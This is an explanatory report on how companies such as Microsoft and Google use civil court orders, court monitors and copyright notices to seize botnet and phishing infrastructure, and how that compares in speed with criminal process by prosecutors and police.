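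If judges continue to accept the theory, a company can seize the infrastructure of several connected services at once. If it had to bring separate cases, an operator who lost a loader could switch to another program on the same servers while lawyers prepared the second case.

### Court monitors

A seizure order covers a list of domains, and the operators can register new ones the next day. The BadBox 2.0 injunction lets Google ask the judge to add more domains, as did the orders in other cases, but a company may have to return to court repeatedly. In Microsoft's suit against Phosphorus, the judge issued four supplementary injunctions because the group kept rebuilding. According to Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024), the company also needed a supplementary injunction against Storm-1152 in July 2024, more than seven months after the first order.

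Microsoft's *DCU law fighting cybercrime* describes returning to the judge for each new domain as much too slow against hackers who work for a state. Microsoft's lawyers borrowed the idea of a court monitor, also called a special master, which they associate mainly with divorce cases, where a court sometimes appoints someone to handle recurring disputes. The judge sets criteria in advance for recognising the hackers' domains, and Microsoft has to show the monitor that a new domain meets them.

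Microsoft says it can get a telephone hearing with the monitor within 24 to 48 hours. This seems to be the only turnaround time it has published, and it excludes the time Microsoft needs to find the domain and the time the registry needs to act afterwards. If a registry took the three business days allowed in the BadBox 2.0 order, the whole process could take most of a week. A registry that expects these requests could be much quicker.

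Monitors can serve for years. The monitor in Microsoft's case against the Russian group Strontium, which began in August 2016, served until March 2025. Another oversaw the case against Nickel, a Chinese group, from its start in December 2021 until June 2025. Microsoft now routinely uses monitors in cases against state-backed groups from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It has used them less often against ordinary criminals, although it did so in the case over pirated copies of Cobalt Strike.

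Dwyer and colleagues see another benefit. Judges may lack the technical knowledge to question a request that only one side presents, and an expert monitor can examine it properly. But the monitor also hears mainly from Microsoft, and has no power beyond the court's. A group can escape both by moving to a registry outside the United States. It might also change how it names and registers domains so that new ones no longer fit the criteria.

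For criminal services, Microsoft often relies on its copyright programme, Statutory Automated Disruption, to deal with replacements. It planned to feed its findings on Amadey and StealC into the programme.

### RedVDS and the English courts

In January 2026, Microsoft sued RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to criminals for as little as $24 a month. It was Microsoft's first major civil action outside the United States. In one month, more than 2,600 of these machines sent Microsoft's customers an average of a million phishing messages a day, according to Microsoft (2026). The criminals paid for the machines instead of infecting them, so RedVDS was not a botnet, but its marketplace and customer portal depended on two domains that a court could seize.

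Microsoft went to court in Florida and the United Kingdom. Two fraud victims joined it as co-plaintiffs: H2-Pharma, an Alabama drug company that had lost more than $7.3 million, and a Florida condominium association that had lost nearly $500,000. Their losses were direct and easy to measure, unlike the harm to Microsoft's reputation.

The UK courts were a practical choice. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* reports that a UK-based provider hosted the RedVDS infrastructure and that more than 7,500 of the victims were in the country. A British hosting company with no American business is outside a Florida judge's direct power, but an English judge can order it to act.

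The legal basis of the English order is less clear. Walsh, Mercer and Bugg, of the law firm Stewarts, wrote after the announcement that details of the UK proceedings were not yet public. They inferred from the seizure notice on the RedVDS website that Microsoft had based its claim on the use of pirated copies of Windows Server, which would make this a copyright case. If so, Microsoft would not have needed an English equivalent of RICO or proof of each fraud RedVDS's customers committed.

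In England, *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975) sets the general test for urgent injunctions. The applicant must show a serious question to be tried, which is easier than showing likely success, as American law requires. The judge then asks whether damages would be an adequate remedy and which side an order would hurt more. An applicant who applies without notifying the defendant must disclose every important fact, including those that help the defendant, and must normally promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. English judges also accept claims against "persons unknown", and had granted orders against unidentified hackers by 2017.

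England has no All Writs Act, but its copyright law allows court orders against companies that have done nothing wrong. Section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets the High Court grant an injunction against a service provider that knows somebody is using its service to infringe copyright. Microsoft could have met the knowledge requirement by sending the host its evidence. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft used this section or the court's general power to grant injunctions. The choice could affect who pays. In *Cartier v British Telecommunications* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that trademark owners should normally cover an innocent internet provider's costs of blocking websites.

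## What have companies done with these orders since 2010?

Microsoft obtained its first order of this kind in February 2010, a year after it helped organise the Conficker Working Group. It reached its 40th court-authorised disruption, by its own count, in September 2026. The early cases cut botnets off from their operators. Most recent cases target businesses that sell tools and accounts to other criminals, where there may be no single command channel to cut.

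### Waledac and Rustock

Waledac was a botnet of hundreds of thousands of PCs that sent billions of spam messages. The infected PCs passed instructions to each other and looked up a set of domains when they ran out of working peers. On 22 February 2010, a federal judge in Virginia ordered Verisign to cut off 277 domains without warning the operators. Researchers meanwhile fed the infected PCs false lists of peers, which stopped them from passing instructions to each other.

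Richard Boscovich, a former federal prosecutor who leads the Digital Crimes Unit's litigation, took the idea from asset forfeiture, the law that lets the state seize property used for crime. He told Microsoft that registering a domain is like leasing property, so a court can take the domain away from someone who uses it to do harm.

Rustock was a much larger source of spam, sending more than 30 billion messages a day at its peak, up to 30–40% of the world's spam, according to Microsoft. Its infected PCs connected to fixed IP addresses, so seizing domains would not have been enough. In March 2011, a federal court in Seattle allowed Microsoft to enter hosting companies' premises with US Marshals and seize the servers. They visited five companies in seven cities.

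Trademark law made it easier to seize Rustock's servers. The Lanham Act lets a judge order the surprise seizure of counterfeit goods and the sellers' records, and Rustock's spam advertised counterfeit drugs and misused Microsoft's name. The servers also provided evidence, and Microsoft later referred the case for criminal investigation.

Rustock was unusually exposed because all its command servers were in the United States. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Inside Microsoft’s Global Operation to Disrupt Lumma Stealer’s 2,300-Domain Malware Network* (2025), Boscovich recalled, "we just took the whole thing down". He said operators now spread their servers around the world, which makes it hard to remove them all at once.

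### Hackers who work for states

In 2016, Microsoft began using the same kind of lawsuit against espionage groups, starting with Strontium, the Russian group also known as Fancy Bear. Strontium registered domains that resembled Microsoft's and used them in emails meant to trick chosen targets into installing a program that gave the hackers remote access. In August 2016, Microsoft obtained an order redirecting those domains to a sinkhole.

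A spam botnet has hundreds of thousands of victims, whose computers lead investigators to its command servers, while an espionage group has few victims and tries to blend in with ordinary traffic. Boscovich told Microsoft that some groups registered domains and left them idle for several years before using them. Investigators noticed that the domains carried malware specific to each attack, so they searched other domains for traces of it and used the matches as evidence in court.

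Strontium kept registering new domains, so Microsoft asked for a court monitor. Microsoft's *DCU Overview 2019* (2019) says the court responded to each new request within 24 hours, faster than the 24 to 48 hours Boscovich gives for monitors in general.

These cases involve few domains compared with botnet cases. The 2019 order against the North Korean group Thallium covered 50 domains. In 2024, Microsoft and NGO-ISAC, which shares security information among non-profits, obtained an order for 66 domains belonging to Star Blizzard, a Russian group that targeted officials and campaigners. The US Justice Department seized other Star Blizzard domains at the same time, bringing the total to more than 100.

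Boscovich says the aim is to make espionage more expensive by forcing the groups to protect their infrastructure better. Microsoft does not seem to have published any measure of that cost. The monitor in the Strontium case served for more than eight years, which suggests that Microsoft could keep responding quickly, but also that the group kept obtaining new domains.

### Necurs and six million future names

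Microsoft combined a court order with the Conficker Working Group's method to disrupt the Necurs botnet. The botnet's operators rented out its infected computers to other criminals and relied on a domain generation algorithm if they lost their usual servers. Microsoft worked out the algorithm and predicted more than six million domain names it would produce over the next 25 months.

That is about 7,900 names a day, sixteen times as many as Conficker's first two variants produced together but a sixth of variant C's output. In March 2020, a federal court in New York ordered the seizure of the botnet's American infrastructure. The court had no authority over names with foreign domain endings, so Microsoft sent those names to the registries that managed them and asked the registries to block them. Microsoft says 35 countries took part in the operation.

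The long list removed some of the time pressure that had troubled the Conficker group, because registries could block names months before an infected computer would look for them. Blocking them still required the registries' cooperation. In Conficker's case, leaving a fraction of a percent of the names unblocked would have been enough to let the operator back in. Microsoft says it blocked the six million names but does not seem to have published how many each registry blocked, or whether any refused.

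Microsoft used a smaller version of this approach in April 2022 against ZLoader, malware that stole passwords and installed ransomware. According to Microsoft, the court order covered 65 command domains and another 319 produced by ZLoader's domain generation algorithm (DGA). The order also blocked future registrations.

### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a legitimate program that security staff use to imitate a break-in on their own or a client's network. Criminals remove the licence check and use these "cracked" copies for real break-ins. Each group of criminals runs its own command servers, so the copies do not form a botnet, and shutting down one group's servers does not affect another group's.

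In March 2023, Microsoft, Health-ISAC and Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, obtained an order from a federal court in New York against the servers and domains behind cracked copies of the software. New ones kept appearing, and Microsoft has dealt with them through a court monitor and its copyright programme.

Boscovich said in July 2025 that the number of cracked copies hosted in the United States had fallen by 80–90%. He gave no starting figure or dates. He also said that criminals now had to go outside the United States, so part of the fall was relocation. Relocation still has some value if foreign servers are slower or easier to block, but the drop in US hosting does not show that attacks fell by the same amount.

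### Statutory Automated Disruption

In Microsoft's copyright programme, investigators first take apart the malware's code to see whether it uses Microsoft's application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions a program calls to use features of Windows or another Microsoft product. Malware very often uses them. Microsoft's terms of use restrict what people may do with its APIs, and Microsoft treats their use in malware as a breach of its copyright.

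It then sends the company that hosts the command server a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the same kind that film studios send about pirated films. The Act protects a host from damages for its customers' copyright infringement only if the host promptly removes the material after receiving a valid notice. A host that ignores the notice could be liable for up to $150,000 for each work if a court finds the infringement wilful.

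The copyright argument is open to question. Boscovich told Microsoft that the idea came from *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which he says the courts ruled that APIs are copyrightable. An appeals court ruled this in 2014, but the Supreme Court left the question open in 2021. It assumed that copyright could cover the code and decided that Google's copying was fair use. A malware author could also argue that calling Windows' functions, as every Windows program does, copies nothing.

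Few malware authors will make that argument. To contest a notice, a customer must give the host a name and address and accept the authority of a US court. An innocent customer can do this, but the host must normally wait at least ten business days before restoring the material.

Microsoft uses automated monitoring to find new infrastructure, and presumably software to prepare the notices, but removal is not automatic, despite the programme's name, because each host still has to act. The legal position abroad is less clear. Microsoft says the programme also relies on equivalent foreign laws, while Boscovich says the company cannot compel foreign providers with a DMCA notice. Microsoft shares its notices with foreign registries and security companies, some of which treat a copyright violation as a breach of their own contracts.

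Microsoft describes its copyright notice programme as rapid but does not seem to have published how many notices it sends or how long hosts take to comply. The nearest figure is from the 2025 case against Lumma, a password stealer. The investigator Derek Richardson said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that replacement domains in that case stayed up for 8 to 24 hours. Registries and registrars were also helping voluntarily, so the figure cannot show how well the copyright notices work by themselves.

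### From botnets to criminal services

Microsoft's public list includes ten cases from late 2023 to June 2026, and all but one, Star Blizzard, targeted people who sell something to other criminals. Boscovich contrasts these sellers with Rustock's operator, who ran the botnet himself and charged customers to send their spam. Today a developer sells a kit, and each buyer sets up their own servers.

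Criminals who send phishing messages need thousands of email accounts because companies close fraudulent ones quickly. Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* explains that they can buy accounts from groups such as Storm-1152 and spend their time on fraud instead of creating accounts. Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and also sold tools for getting past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to show that a customer is human. The December 2023 order took down its account shop and three sites selling the CAPTCHA tools, according to National Law Review's *Kudos to Microsoft's Takedown of Storm-1152* (2023). Microsoft reports that fraudulent sign-ups then fell by about 60%.

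A seizure can hurt a service's customers as well as its owner, because customers often combine several services. According to Microsoft (2026), some criminals used a kit called Tycoon 2FA to send phishing messages from virtual computers rented from RedVDS. But customers who lose one supplier can look for another, and may keep what they have already bought.

Microsoft seized Fox Tempest's domain in May 2026, which stopped the group from selling certificates through that site. Microsoft also had to revoke the certificates, because the seizure alone would not have disarmed malware that criminals had already signed. The Digital Crimes Unit expected the group to adapt, according to Piracy Monitor's *Fox Tempest malware-signing service taken down by Microsoft*.

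The case that Microsoft announced on 14 October 2026 covered YAM Store, a Chinese-language marketplace, and the phishing kits connected with it. It began in 2025, when Japanese police noticed waves of fraudulent messages aimed at people in Japan. The police and Microsoft traced the messages to a kit called CoGUI, which provides ready-made copies of the websites of banks, government agencies and well-known brands. By mid-2026, many criminals were moving to another kit, Iron Man, which had more than 2,300 prepared pages on subjects such as unpaid tolls, parcels and taxes. Several campaigns shared infrastructure, which led the investigators to YAM Store.

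YAM Store sold Microsoft and Google accounts for sending the messages. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Microsoft Disrupts Global Yam Store Network Behind One Billion Phishin* that its operators obtained some of them by finding domains that real organisations had let expire, rebuilding the websites so that the organisations seemed active, and applying for Microsoft 365 accounts in their names. They also invented organisations, probably with AI-generated text and forged documents. Buyers could choose accounts by age, subscription and type of organisation, such as a school or a non-profit.

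The phishing kits accounted for more than a billion emails and texts between January and October. Microsoft worked with Health-ISAC and Japan's National Police Agency and obtained a US court order to seize and redirect domains used by YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man. It also disabled more than 20,000 accounts connected to the marketplace. Greig reports that Microsoft was still blocking more than 100,000 domains used for impersonation.

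The court order probably contributed little to the two large numbers. Microsoft can close accounts on its own service under its terms of use, and it can block domains in its own browser and email filters without seizing them. People who use other companies' products may still be able to reach a domain that Microsoft has only blocked.

### Google and other plaintiffs

Google is the only other company that regularly brings such cases. It sued Glupteba's operators in 2021 and, in April 2023, the distributors of CryptBot, which steals passwords and had infected about 670,000 computers in the previous year. The distributors, several of them in Pakistan, spread the malware by offering altered copies of Google Chrome and Google Earth Pro. A federal court in New York let Google take down their current and future domains. Suing the distributors slows new infections but leaves CryptBot's developers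 free to find other distributors.

The 2025 suit against BadBox 2.0 targeted a traditional botnet. In November of that year, Google sued 25 unnamed people over Lighthouse, a Chinese phishing kit for fake toll and parcel messages. Google estimated that the kit had harmed more than a million people in over 120 countries, and found its own branding in more than 100 of the kit's templates. It reported that Lighthouse had shut down the day after the company announced the suit. Fake toll and parcel messages continued, however, and Iron Man was selling pages for the same scams in 2026.

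In January 2026, Google used a court order to take down dozens of domains behind IPIDEA, a network that sold access to other people's home internet connections. In September, Google and Microsoft took down a $66 million marketplace for virtual machines, according to *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines* (Cawley, 2026).

Other companies sue occasionally. Meta brought a case in 2021 over more than 39,000 phishing pages that imitated Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2024, the Linux Foundation's LF Projects joined Microsoft in a suit that led to the seizure of 240 domains from a phishing service using the LF Projects trademark ONNX.

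The table shows the main cases. The plaintiff is Microsoft unless the table says otherwise.

| Date | Court | Target | What the plaintiff seized or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Eastern Virginia | Waledac | 277 domains |
| March 2011 | Western Washington | Rustock | Servers at five hosting companies |
| August 2016 | Eastern Virginia | Strontium | Domains resembling Microsoft's |
| December 2019 | Eastern Virginia | Thallium | 50 domains |
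| March 2020 | Eastern New York | Necurs | US infrastructure; over six million future names, partly by consent |
| March 2023 | Eastern New York | Cracked Cobalt Strike | Command servers and domains |
| April 2023 | Southern New York | CryptBot (Google) | Domains used to spread it |
| December 2023 | Southern New York | Storm-1152 | Four websites |
| May 2025 | Southern New York | BadBox 2.0 (Google) | Command domains |
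| November 2025 | Southern New York | Lighthouse (Google) | Service closed after the suit |
| May 2026 | US federal court | Fox Tempest | Website domain |
| October 2026 | US federal court | YAM Store, CoGUI, Iron Man | Domains |

### Why so few companies sue

Forty disruptions since early 2010 average out to fewer than three a year, although the pace has risen. Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit* lists six announcements in the first ten months of 2026.

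Most companies lack either the injury or the evidence needed to get these orders. A bank loses money to malware but usually sees only its own customers' losses, not the command servers. A security company may know every server but has suffered little harm to sue over. Microsoft and Google have both, because criminals abuse their software and brands, and because they can observe attacks on a huge number of devices. Microsoft analyses more than 78 trillion security signals a day, according to the company's *Digital Crimes Unit* (2021).

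The work is also expensive, and most of the benefit goes to others. Microsoft chose Lumma from about half a dozen candidates and filed its case roughly six months later. Its staff had to analyse the malware, contact providers in several countries and agree on technical wording that each could follow. After the seizure, they had to run the sinkhole, pass on the victims' addresses and watch for new servers. A rival that contributed nothing would see much the same reduction in malware.

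Many companies can achieve part of what these orders do without going to court. Boscovich estimated that about 60% of the providers Microsoft contacts can act under their own terms of use, while about 40% want a court order. A smaller company with good evidence can contact the providers that can act without an order, or give its findings to Microsoft, as the security companies ESET and BitSight have done.

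Microsoft also avoids some targets. Richardson said that malware whose domains, registrars and servers are all Russian would not be a high priority, because the company can do little about it. Most cases that reach a judge therefore involve malware that a US order or a cooperative provider can at least partly disrupt. Their results probably overstate what the same lawsuit would achieve against malware chosen at random.

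## Is a civil order faster than criminal process?

Microsoft got its first order against Amadey and StealC one day after filing. Prosecutors can be just as quick. The US Justice Department brings its own civil suits against botnets, and judges have decided those within days too. In either kind of case, the investigation before filing takes most of the time. So whether companies are faster depends mainly on how long they and the police take to prepare, and on how soon each can act again when the operator moves.

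### Warrants and the 2016 change to Rule 41

American police normally need a search warrant to copy the contents of a server. A seizure warrant lets them take property connected with a crime, including a domain name. For either warrant, a judge must find probable cause, meaning that sworn facts give a reasonable basis for believing the police's account. The police do not need to know who the operator is, and the operator gets no warning.

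Warrants used to work badly for infected computers because judges could generally approve searches only in their own districts. To find out which version of a program was running on PCs across the country, FBI agents might have had to apply for identical warrants in all 94 federal districts at once, according to the Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”*. In 2013, a judge in Texas also refused to approve a remote search because the government could not show where the computer was, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*.

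The Justice Department proposed changing Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, and the change took effect on 1 December 2016 after a three-year review. Coppage explains in *The New Rule 41* that one judge can now approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts, or of a computer whose location someone has concealed by technical means. Agents must still show probable cause. Caldwell, then head of the department's Criminal Division, stressed in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants* that the change allowed no search technique that the law did not already permit.

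A single US court can now authorise a disruption operation that covers many states. In April 2026, the FBI sent commands to hacked TP-Link routers in more than 23 states with permission from a federal court in Pennsylvania, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of these home and small-office routers so that they looked up domain names on servers it controlled. The commands collected evidence, restored the normal settings and closed the hackers' way in. Owners could undo the changes with the reset button.

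### Civil suits by the government

Two federal laws let the Justice Department seek civil injunctions, one against fraud (section 1345 of the criminal code) and one against illegal interception of communications (section 2521). Malware that steals bank logins usually involves both, since it intercepts what the victim types and then deceives the bank. Congress passed the fraud law so that the attorney general could "put a speedy end to a fraud scheme".

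A company normally has to prove irreparable harm. The Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law* (2016), filed against Avalanche, argues that the government does not have to under these laws, because Congress has already decided that such conduct harms the public. Courts disagree about whether the government must show probable cause or prove that the crime is more likely than not. A company has to show that it will probably win, which is close to the second, stricter standard. The government also doesn't have to deposit security. Its civil suits are therefore probably a little easier to win than Microsoft's.

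The memorandum also argues that sending an infected PC's traffic to a substitute server is neither a search nor a seizure under the Constitution, because the PC works for its owner exactly as before. If so, the government needs no warrant for that step, though it did apply for a separate order to record the addresses of the computers that connected to the server.

In the memorandum, prosecutors cite as precedents the orders Microsoft obtained in its private cases against Waledac, Rustock and ZeroAccess. The ZeroAccess order directed 45 American internet providers to block their customers from reaching certain addresses.

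### Coreflood

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed and stole their bank logins. By the time the Department of Justice acted against it in April 2011, it had been running for nearly ten years and had infected more than two million computers. Defenders had known about it for some time. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that it had infected about 378,000 PCs by 2008, including computers at hospitals and government agencies.

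The court stage took about a day. On 11 April, prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 John Does. On 12 April, the judge issued a temporary restraining order, and agents used search warrants to seize five command servers and a seizure warrant to take the botnet's domains. The next day, the government emailed the papers to the defendants.

The temporary restraining order let the government run a substitute server, which sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running Coreflood. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep resending the command. Meanwhile, the operators could not update their program, and antivirus companies had time to update their software to detect it.

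By 22 April, daily contacts from infected computers to the substitute server had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and more than 75% abroad, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). One PC can make several contacts a day, so these figures do not exactly measure the drop in infected computers. Nobody sent the stop command to computers abroad, which suggests that antivirus updates caused much of the decline.

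One hospital network found that about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers were infected with Coreflood. Because the program had already stopped, staff could focus on repairs instead of rushing to stop the loss of data. The FBI also offered to remove Coreflood from identifiable victims' computers if they consented in writing.

The government, as well as private companies, can bring a civil case against a botnet. Prosecutors disrupted the Coreflood botnet as part of a criminal investigation, with help from Microsoft and other companies, and did not name any defendants.

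### GameOver Zeus and Avalanche

GameOver Zeus appeared around September 2011 and infected between 500,000 and a million computers. The FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. Because it was a peer-to-peer botnet, the government needed both to seize servers, which it did under criminal powers, and to redirect the infected computers, which it did under a civil injunction.

Prosecutors filed the civil case on 26 May 2014, and the disruption began before the end of the month. On 2 June, they announced the disruption and unsealed a 14-count indictment against the alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev. Police in more than ten countries and many companies took part, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. About six weeks later, the Department of Justice reported that nearly all the active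 infected computers were contacting only the government's server and the number of infections had fallen by 31%.

The indictment did not lead to a quick arrest. Caldwell later announced a reward for information leading to Bogachev's capture (*Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Announces Reward for Cyber Fugitive*). If the losses were spread evenly over the botnet's 32 months, victims lost about $3 million a month before the disruption.

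Avalanche rented out fast-flux hosting for $150 a week. Security companies briefly shut it down in November 2009, about a year after researchers discovered it. The international investigation that ended it took four years. The Justice Department seems to have filed its civil suit on 21 November 2016. The takedown followed on 30 November, one day before the change to Rule 41 took effect. Police searched 37 premises and arrested five people.

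A judge can approve a disruption even if the case doesn't give the defendants' real names, no matter who brings it. The FBI had used search warrants and wiretaps to read the administrators' private chats, where it found a list of more than 100 customer accounts, but the civil suit still named the administrators only as "Flux" and "Flux2".

### How long the cases took

The table measures from the earliest known activity to a court-backed seizure or, for Conficker, to the registries' agreement to block names.

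| Case | Led by | Earliest known activity | Seizure or block | Gap | Arrests or sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Registries and volunteers | November 2008 | February 2009 | Under 3 months | None by January 2011 |
| Coreflood | State | About 2001 | April 2011 | Nearly 10 years | None announced with the seizure |
| GameOver Zeus | State | September 2011 | May 2014 | 2 years 8 months | One man indicted but not caught |
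| Avalanche | State | December 2008 | November 2016 | Nearly 8 years | Five arrests at the takedown |
| Fake ONNX | Microsoft and LF Projects | Unclear | November 2024 | Unclear | Sentences in February 2026 |
| RaccoonO365 | Microsoft and Health-ISAC | July 2024 | September 2025 | 14 months | Arrests in December 2025 |
| RedVDS | Microsoft, with police | March 2025 or earlier | January 2026 | At least 10 months | None announced with the seizure |
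| Tycoon 2FA | Microsoft, with Europol | 2023 or earlier | February 2026 | At least 2 years | None announced with the seizure |
| Kimwolf | State | December 2025 or earlier | March 2026 | At least 3 months | Action against suspects in Canada and Germany |
| Sality | State | 2003 | August 2026 | About 23 years | None announced with the seizure |
| Gootloader | State | 2018 | November 2026 | About 8 years | Police also pursued suspects |

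At first sight, companies look much faster. RaccoonO365 lasted 14 months before Microsoft took 338 of its websites. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, had been running since 2003 by the time police and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it, according to the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

But the gap measures how long the malware survived, which may be longer than anyone spent investigating it. The Avalanche investigation lasted about half as long as Avalanche did. Sality may have been a low priority for most of its 23 years, and no company stopped it with a lawsuit in that time either.

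The recent cases also can't have long gaps. A service that started in July 2024 could have lasted at most 29 months by December 2026. The table omits any service that started that month and hasn't been seized yet, and the gap for any such service is still growing. Most of the cases Microsoft led are recent, so this makes its record look better.

Microsoft also chooses targets it can reach, and it is likely to notice a phishing kit that imitates its own login page before the police do. Neither companies nor police publish lists of the investigations they abandoned. Several of the cases are mixed, since police helped against RedVDS and Tycoon 2FA, and companies helped in nearly all of the state's operations.

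The state can move quickly, as it did against Kimwolf. XLab measured the botnet in December 2025, and by March 2026 American authorities had disrupted its command servers while police in Canada and Germany acted against individuals, according to the Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Kimwolf was launching some of the largest attacks on record, which probably made it a higher priority.

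### When both pursue the same target

Comparing the civil and criminal routes against the same target would be fairer, but there are few examples. In the Amadey and StealC case, Microsoft got its temporary restraining order a few days before police took down servers in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* describes Microsoft's takedown as simultaneous with the police operation. The dates therefore can't show which side could have acted first, since whichever was ready earlier presumably waited for the other.

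Strontium, the Russian military group that Microsoft now calls Forest Blizzard, has faced civil and criminal action separately. Microsoft obtained a court monitor against the group in 2016. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *A Peek Inside Microsoft's Global Fight Against Cyber Threats* (2025), Steven Masada, who runs Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, recalled that when the group attacked Ukrainian infrastructure during the 2022 invasion, Microsoft went back to the same monitor and seized the domains the group was using.

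In January 2024, the FBI used Moobot, malware already on some of the group's hijacked routers, to delete the hackers' files, and then blocked remote access to the routers, according to the Department of Justice. The TP-Link operation came in April 2026, about two years after the group began hijacking those routers. Microsoft's response in 2022 was probably much quicker, since it already had a court order. But seizing domains would not have repaired the routers' settings.

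### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is a series of international police operations against the malware that ransomware gangs use to get into networks. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together, has supported it since 2022. The first seizures came in May 2024, so preparation took about two years. The figures in the table come from Fortune (2024), Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again*, Eurojust, including its *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

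| Round | Servers | Domains | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | 20 international arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | One main suspect arrested |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | No arrests listed |
| November 2026 | 235 | 257 | No arrests listed |

A year passed between the first two rounds, but only five to seven months between the later ones. Police have become better at repeating these operations, probably because the prosecutors, investigators and companies already know each other. Each round targets several kinds of malware, so the interval doesn't measure how quickly police can respond when one operator moves. In the clearest case of police targeting the same malware again, they dismantled another 102 StealC servers in November 2026, five months after the June round. How much of that time they needed to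 find the servers is not public.

### The stages side by side

The next table compares the stages of a case, using the best-documented times for each route. The state's column includes the government's civil suits.

| Stage | Company's civil suit | State | Voluntary blocking by registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company sees attacks on its own customers | Police often learn from victims and companies | Researchers report names to the registry |
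| Investigation | About six months for Lumma | Four years for Avalanche | Researchers could compute Conficker's names within weeks |
| Authorisation | One day for Amadey and StealC | One day for Coreflood | No court; the registry decides |
| Execution | Three to five business days for registries in the BadBox 2.0 order | Same day for Coreflood; several days for each Endgame round | Under three weeks to organise more than 100 registries |
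| Arrest | A company can only refer the case; arrests came three months after the RaccoonO365 seizure | At the takedown for Avalanche; none for GameOver Zeus at the time | Registries have no such power |
| Action after the operator moves | Hearing with a court monitor in 24–48 hours | A new order or warrant; five months between StealC seizures | Hours for a willing registry; in advance if the names are predictable |

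Authorisation is equally quick for companies and the state, and it takes up a tiny part of the total time. If the judge in the Lumma case took one day to issue the order, that was less than 1% of the roughly six months Microsoft spent on the case. A company that wants to act sooner has to investigate faster, and AI tools like those Microsoft used on Amadey and StealC may help.

Microsoft's advantage is clearest after the first seizure, when it can turn to a court monitor or send copyright notices. Lumma's replacement domains lasted a day at most. Prosecutors can also return to the judge quickly, as in the Coreflood case, where the judge issued a supplementary TRO on the same day as the original. A judge could presumably appoint a monitor in a government case too, but all the known monitors serve in private cases.

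Voluntary blocking is faster than either a civil order or criminal process when domain registries agree to it, as the registries for the main generic top-level domains did against Conficker. It fails when a registry refuses, and registries cannot seize a server. It works much better against malware with predictable domains than against a phishing service whose owner can choose any domain name.

The claim that civil orders are faster is only partly right. A company with good data on the malware and cooperative providers can probably prepare a first takedown faster than an international police operation can, but no one has measured the size of that advantage on comparable cases. The evidence that civil orders are faster is better for replacement domains, although it comes mostly from Microsoft.

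### Proof, secrecy, staff and borders

Police take longer partly because they usually want to convict the operators as well as disrupt the malware. To get a conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt who ran it. A company seeking a civil seizure has to show only that the domains probably belong to the malware's operators, and it doesn't have to identify them. Prosecutors don't have to identify them either when they want only to cut the command channel, as with Coreflood.

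Civil and criminal proceedings can both be kept secret before the seizure. Afterwards, a company normally has to unseal its case and notify the defendants within weeks. Prosecutors also have to notify the people they sue, but they can keep the criminal investigation secret for years. In the Avalanche case, the Justice Department asked to black out the technical plan in its memorandum even after the case became public, to protect that investigation and later ones.

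Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit has about 30 investigators, lawyers, analysts and other staff worldwide, and a team of this size can presumably agree on a target and a date quickly. The November 2026 round of Endgame involved police from nine countries, as well as Europol and Eurojust. The Justice Department wrote in 2016 that planning an operation against a botnet often takes months or more. Microsoft doesn't file often, however. Masada said in June 2025 that the company had filed 31 legal actions since 2010, which is about two a year.

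Police wait longest for foreign cooperation when they need evidence from abroad. They usually have to request it through mutual legal assistance, a formal process in which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's. But the process can be quick when a request is urgent. In the Coreflood case, Estonian authorities seized several servers within 11 days of the American seizures. GameOver Zeus relied on infrastructure in half a dozen countries, and the Department of Justice said the success of the operation against it had depended heavily on foreign police.

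A company can skip this process by asking foreign registries and hosting companies to help, or by suing abroad as Microsoft did over RedVDS. If they refuse and a foreign lawsuit is impractical, the company's American order is of little use. Police take longer to assemble a coalition, but its members can then seize servers in several countries in the same week.

### What only prosecutors can do

Prosecutors' best argument is that cutting a command channel leaves the operator free to build another. Only the state can arrest people, search their homes and listen to their conversations. It can also take their money, and by May 2025 Operation Endgame had seized more than €21.2 million in cryptocurrency, as well as servers and domains.

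TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* argues that malware will eventually return without arrests, and cites DanaBot, which was back six months after police disrupted it. DanaBot's return shows that police action can also fail to keep malware offline. The May 2025 round produced 20 international arrest warrants, but a warrant doesn't stop a suspect whose government won't arrest them.

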